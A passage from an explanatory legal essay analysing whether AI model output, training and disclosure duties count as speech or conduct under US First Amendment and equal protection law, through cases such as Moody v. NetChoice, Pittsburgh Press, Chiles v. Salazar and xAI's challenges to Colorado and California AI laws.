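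| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on what the speech communicates, above all on its viewpoint | The rule serves a compelling aim and is narrowly tailored to it |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, so xAI wants courts to treat a duty to change a model as a restriction on speech. The states' defenders want courts to treat it as a rule about decisions.

### Newspapers, parades and websites

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print free replies from political candidates they had attacked. Choosing what to print is part of a newspaper's own expression, so the state could not force it to carry a reply.

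*Hurley* (1995) applied this idea to an anti-discrimination law. Massachusetts courts had ordered the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to admit an Irish-American gay, lesbian and bisexual group marching under its own banner. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order because organisers express a message through their choice of marchers. The organisers had not barred gay people from marching with other groups, so the Court treated the dispute as one about the parade's message rather than about who could take part.

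In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings. Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what separates expression from an ordinary service. The state would be unlikely to agree that a credit score is expressive.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is closer to AI. Texas and Florida had limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. A majority of the justices wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts by its own standards. As the ACLU notes, the Court distinguished feeds that follow only each user's past behaviour and apply no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells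 a language model to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the model to identify them.

xAI's suit against Colorado relies on *303 Creative* and *Moody*, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The comparison with *Moody* fits a chatbot only in part. A developer writes general standards for its model's answers, much as a platform writes rules for posts, but nobody at the company chooses the sentence that a particular user receives. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF respond that a video game's output also varies with what the player does, and the Supreme Court has given games full protection. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC took a middle position. Iorio rejected the idea that everything or nothing about AI is speech, and said that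 some of the things developers do to create a chatbot are expressive.

### When words help someone discriminate

In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), a newspaper printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The city banned sex discrimination in hiring and also banned helping employers do so. The newspaper argued that its page layout was an editorial choice. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city could forbid the headings because the advertisements proposed illegal hiring. The paper remained free to publish editorials against the ban.

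This is the most useful precedent for a state that wants to regulate software vendors, because the newspaper did not hire anyone for the advertised jobs itself. It helped employers discriminate by the way it arranged information, as a vendor's model might.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided 8–1 on 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder for states to treat speech as conduct. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with clients, challenged the ban. Colorado replied that it was regulating a treatment, but the Court held that the state could not turn Chiles's words into conduct by relabelling them. The ban also discriminated by viewpoint, because Chiles could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to become comfortable with their birth sex.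 The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine the ban on talk therapy more strictly, but did not strike down the whole law.

The opinion, which Barnett and Blackman (2026), in *Chiles v. Salazar*, edited for law students, keeps two ways for a law that restricts expression to count as a regulation of conduct:

- The law restricts speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as offering contraband for sale.
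- The law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as a ban on outdoor fires does when it stops a protester from burning a flag.

Both sides cite the decision in their favor. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, says it ends a "labeling game" in which states rename speech. The ACLU compares anti-discrimination laws to a ban on outdoor fires, a comparison it took from the same opinion.

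*Chiles* probably helps the states on disparate treatment. Chiles's clients were free to pursue the changes they discussed, whereas a landlord who rejects a tenant because of race breaks the law. Whether the case helps the states on disparate impact is less certain. The Court required a close causal connection with separately unlawful conduct "like a traditional crime", and the columns in *Pittsburgh Press* openly separated men from women. A neutral-looking score that produces unequal results is less like either example.

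### What courts have said about AI output

The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

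The company compared its chatbot with video games and social media, but Conway found it had not explained how they were alike. To her, the output seemed closer to Barrett's example of a language model that makes the choices itself. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, if it could later show that the output was speech.

Free speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, expresses disbelief at her remark that the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view.

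If the First Amendment covers chatbot output, it would probably defeat most injury claims against chatbot companies, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she asked a federal court in October 2026 to reject the defence.

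Courts have been more willing to protect political content that people make with AI. The ACLU cites rulings that did so by federal judges in California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026. In another California case, Judge John Mendez struck down a law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates before elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez based that decision on a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and did not rule on the First Amendment. All these cases involved people using AI to express their own messages, so the rulings offer little guidance on an answer that a chatbot composes itself.

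In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decision to block posts as protected, but not its decision to recommend them, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. If other judges applied that distinction to AI, a filter that blocks racist answers might get more protection than the training behind a model's ordinary answers.

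### A tenant score

Suppose a vendor's model scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, and a landlord rejects everyone below 60. Two applicants have the same income and payment history, but the model gives one of them 64 and the other 57 because of their names. The state fines the vendor.

The landlord uses the vendor's score to turn an applicant away illegally, so *Pittsburgh Press* and the exception in *Chiles* for speech tied to unlawful conduct both favour the state, even though the score conveys information and the vendor could call it an opinion of the applicant.

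The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older law on background checks, regulates the accuracy of reports on tenants and borrowers. In July 2026 the FTC announced a settlement under the act with RentGrow, whose screening tool had produced inaccurate reports. The ACLU notes that courts have repeatedly upheld the act as a regulation of commercial speech, so even a court that treated a tenant score as speech would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state would have a good chance of winning.

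The vendor would have a stronger position if the model ignored names but marked applicants down for old evictions, and this excluded more Black applicants. Before calling the result unlawful, a court would have to decide whether the landlord had a good enough reason to consider evictions.

### A chatbot's view of affirmative action

When someone asks a chatbot whether affirmative action is fair, no home or job depends on the answer. A law that required the chatbot to call affirmative action fair, or to call it unfair, would prescribe an opinion. A court that treated the answer as speech would apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly strike down either law.

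The doubt in *Garcia* about whether anyone is speaking would probably not save such a law, because the First Amendment also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite *Lamont* in arguing that chatbot users have rights of their own.

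An advocate warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that if AI output is not protected as speech, a government could limit chatbots to answers that recognise only two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting officials decide which answers AI may give. The same protection would apply to a state rule favouring DEI and a federal rule opposing it.

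### One model sold for both uses

The hard case is one where a developer sells a model to landlords for scoring tenants and also offers it to the public as a chatbot. The state regulates only the tenant scores. The developer retrains the model to stop names from affecting those scores. Afterwards, the chatbot defends affirmative action instead of giving both sides of the argument, as it did before.

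In *Pittsburgh Press*, the newspaper could relabel its job columns without changing its editorials, but a language model uses the same weights to produce both the scores and the political answers.

The state would argue that its law never mentioned affirmative action, and that any effect on the chatbot was incidental, like a fire ban's effect on flag burning. The developer would answer that *Chiles* requires courts to look at what a law does in the case at hand, and that *Moody* protects its choices about training. Both have a point, since the state's reasons had nothing to do with the chatbot's political answer and the answer played no part in any unlawful decision.

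When a rule on conduct incidentally burdens expression, courts usually apply a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. They ask whether the burden is greater than the government's aim requires. For a shared model, the answer depends partly on engineering. The developer might correct the scores after the model produces them, as LinkedIn did with its rankings, or apply an internal edit like the one Karvonen and Marks tested only when landlords use the model.

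If either method works, retraining the chatbot was the developer's choice, and the state has a good defence. If only retraining works, and it reliably changes political answers, the developer has a serious First Amendment claim. A court would need evidence about the particular model to decide which is the case.

A model's written assessments are hard to classify as speech or conduct, even if nobody retrains the model. A landlord might ask it whether an applicant's explanation for an old eviction is believable. The reply expresses a judgment in words, but the landlord may also reject the applicant because of it. A state could avoid much of the problem by penalising the landlord's decision and leaving the model's wording unregulated.

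A developer that wants a court to strike down an entire law must also show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, which might include direct messages and payment services as well as news feeds. A law on housing, credit and hiring would often apply to software that produces only a score, so a few chatbot examples that raise constitutional concerns might not be enough to strike it down.

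### Making developers explain their models

A duty to publish information raises a separate problem because it forces a company to speak. Courts apply a lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), when the government requires a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. *Chiles* left that test in place.

California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against those requirements. In a passage the ACLU quotes, the court said they made a company convey its "policy views on intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

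xAI is now testing the same principle against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists what the summary must cover. It includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The duty began on 1 January 2026.

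xAI argues that the law compels speech and would reveal trade secrets, and it wants strict scrutiny. California says the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare models and see where biases might come from. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law for the time being. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains that Bernal saw the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on what it produces. He applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" did not show it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

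The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still comply with the law. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a win for xAI would not settle the constitutional question. But Lawfare points out that the level of scrutiny the court chooses could affect other AI transparency laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends such laws on free speech grounds, arguing that they help citizens and consumers make informed decisions.

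A recent ruling on climate reporting suggests that the Ninth Circuit may treat parts of a disclosure law differently. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Indirect emissions are also reported as numbers, so a requirement can be blocked even when it asks for figures.

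Under these precedents, a state could probably require a vendor to publish the rates at which its model selects each group and how they were calculated. New York City's audit law comes close to this, and the ACLU sees no First Amendment problem with it. Colorado's 2024 act was more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it made developers describe how they managed the risk of discrimination.

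### Whether unequal results can require decisions by race

Even if every court treated tenant scores as conduct, the Justice Department could still argue that disparate-impact liability makes companies discriminate by race. This is one of the two equal protection claims that Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) describe in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the leading precedent on racial preferences, the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programmes had no clear end. After that decision, a state could hardly defend a law requiring employers to add points to Black applicants' scores for the sake of diversity.

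The universities had considered individual applicants' race, however, and a disparate-impact duty need not lead to that. Take the screening model that invites 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The employer could respond in several ways:

- It could set a lower cut-off for Black applicants. That is a decision by race, and Title VII already forbids it.
- It could drop an unjustified penalty for career gaps. Every applicant would then face the same new rule.
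- It could compare many equally accurate models and pick the one with the smallest racial gap. The chosen model might ignore race entirely, but the employer would have considered race when choosing it.

The main disagreement is over the comparison of models. The Justice Department thinks a racial purpose taints even a neutral change, but the Supreme Court did not decide that in *Students for Fair Admissions*. In 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had adopted race-neutral admissions rules partly to make its intake more diverse. That left a ruling for the school in place, but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

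In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court allowed disparate-impact claims over housing but warned that basing liability only on a statistical gap could push companies towards quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. A law that lets companies justify their criteria, as Title VII does, is therefore constitutionally safer than one that requires equal rates or one that, like Colorado's 2024 act, does not state that defence.

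Correcting disparate treatment does not raise this problem. If a developer trains a model to give an application the same score under a Black name and a White name, race affects the decision less.

The equal protection argument is also much weaker for age and disability. Courts apply strict scrutiny to government classifications by race and intermediate scrutiny to those by sex, but only the rational-basis test to those by age or disability. Even if the Justice Department won on race, equal protection would probably allow a state to make developers look for models that reject fewer older or disabled applicants.
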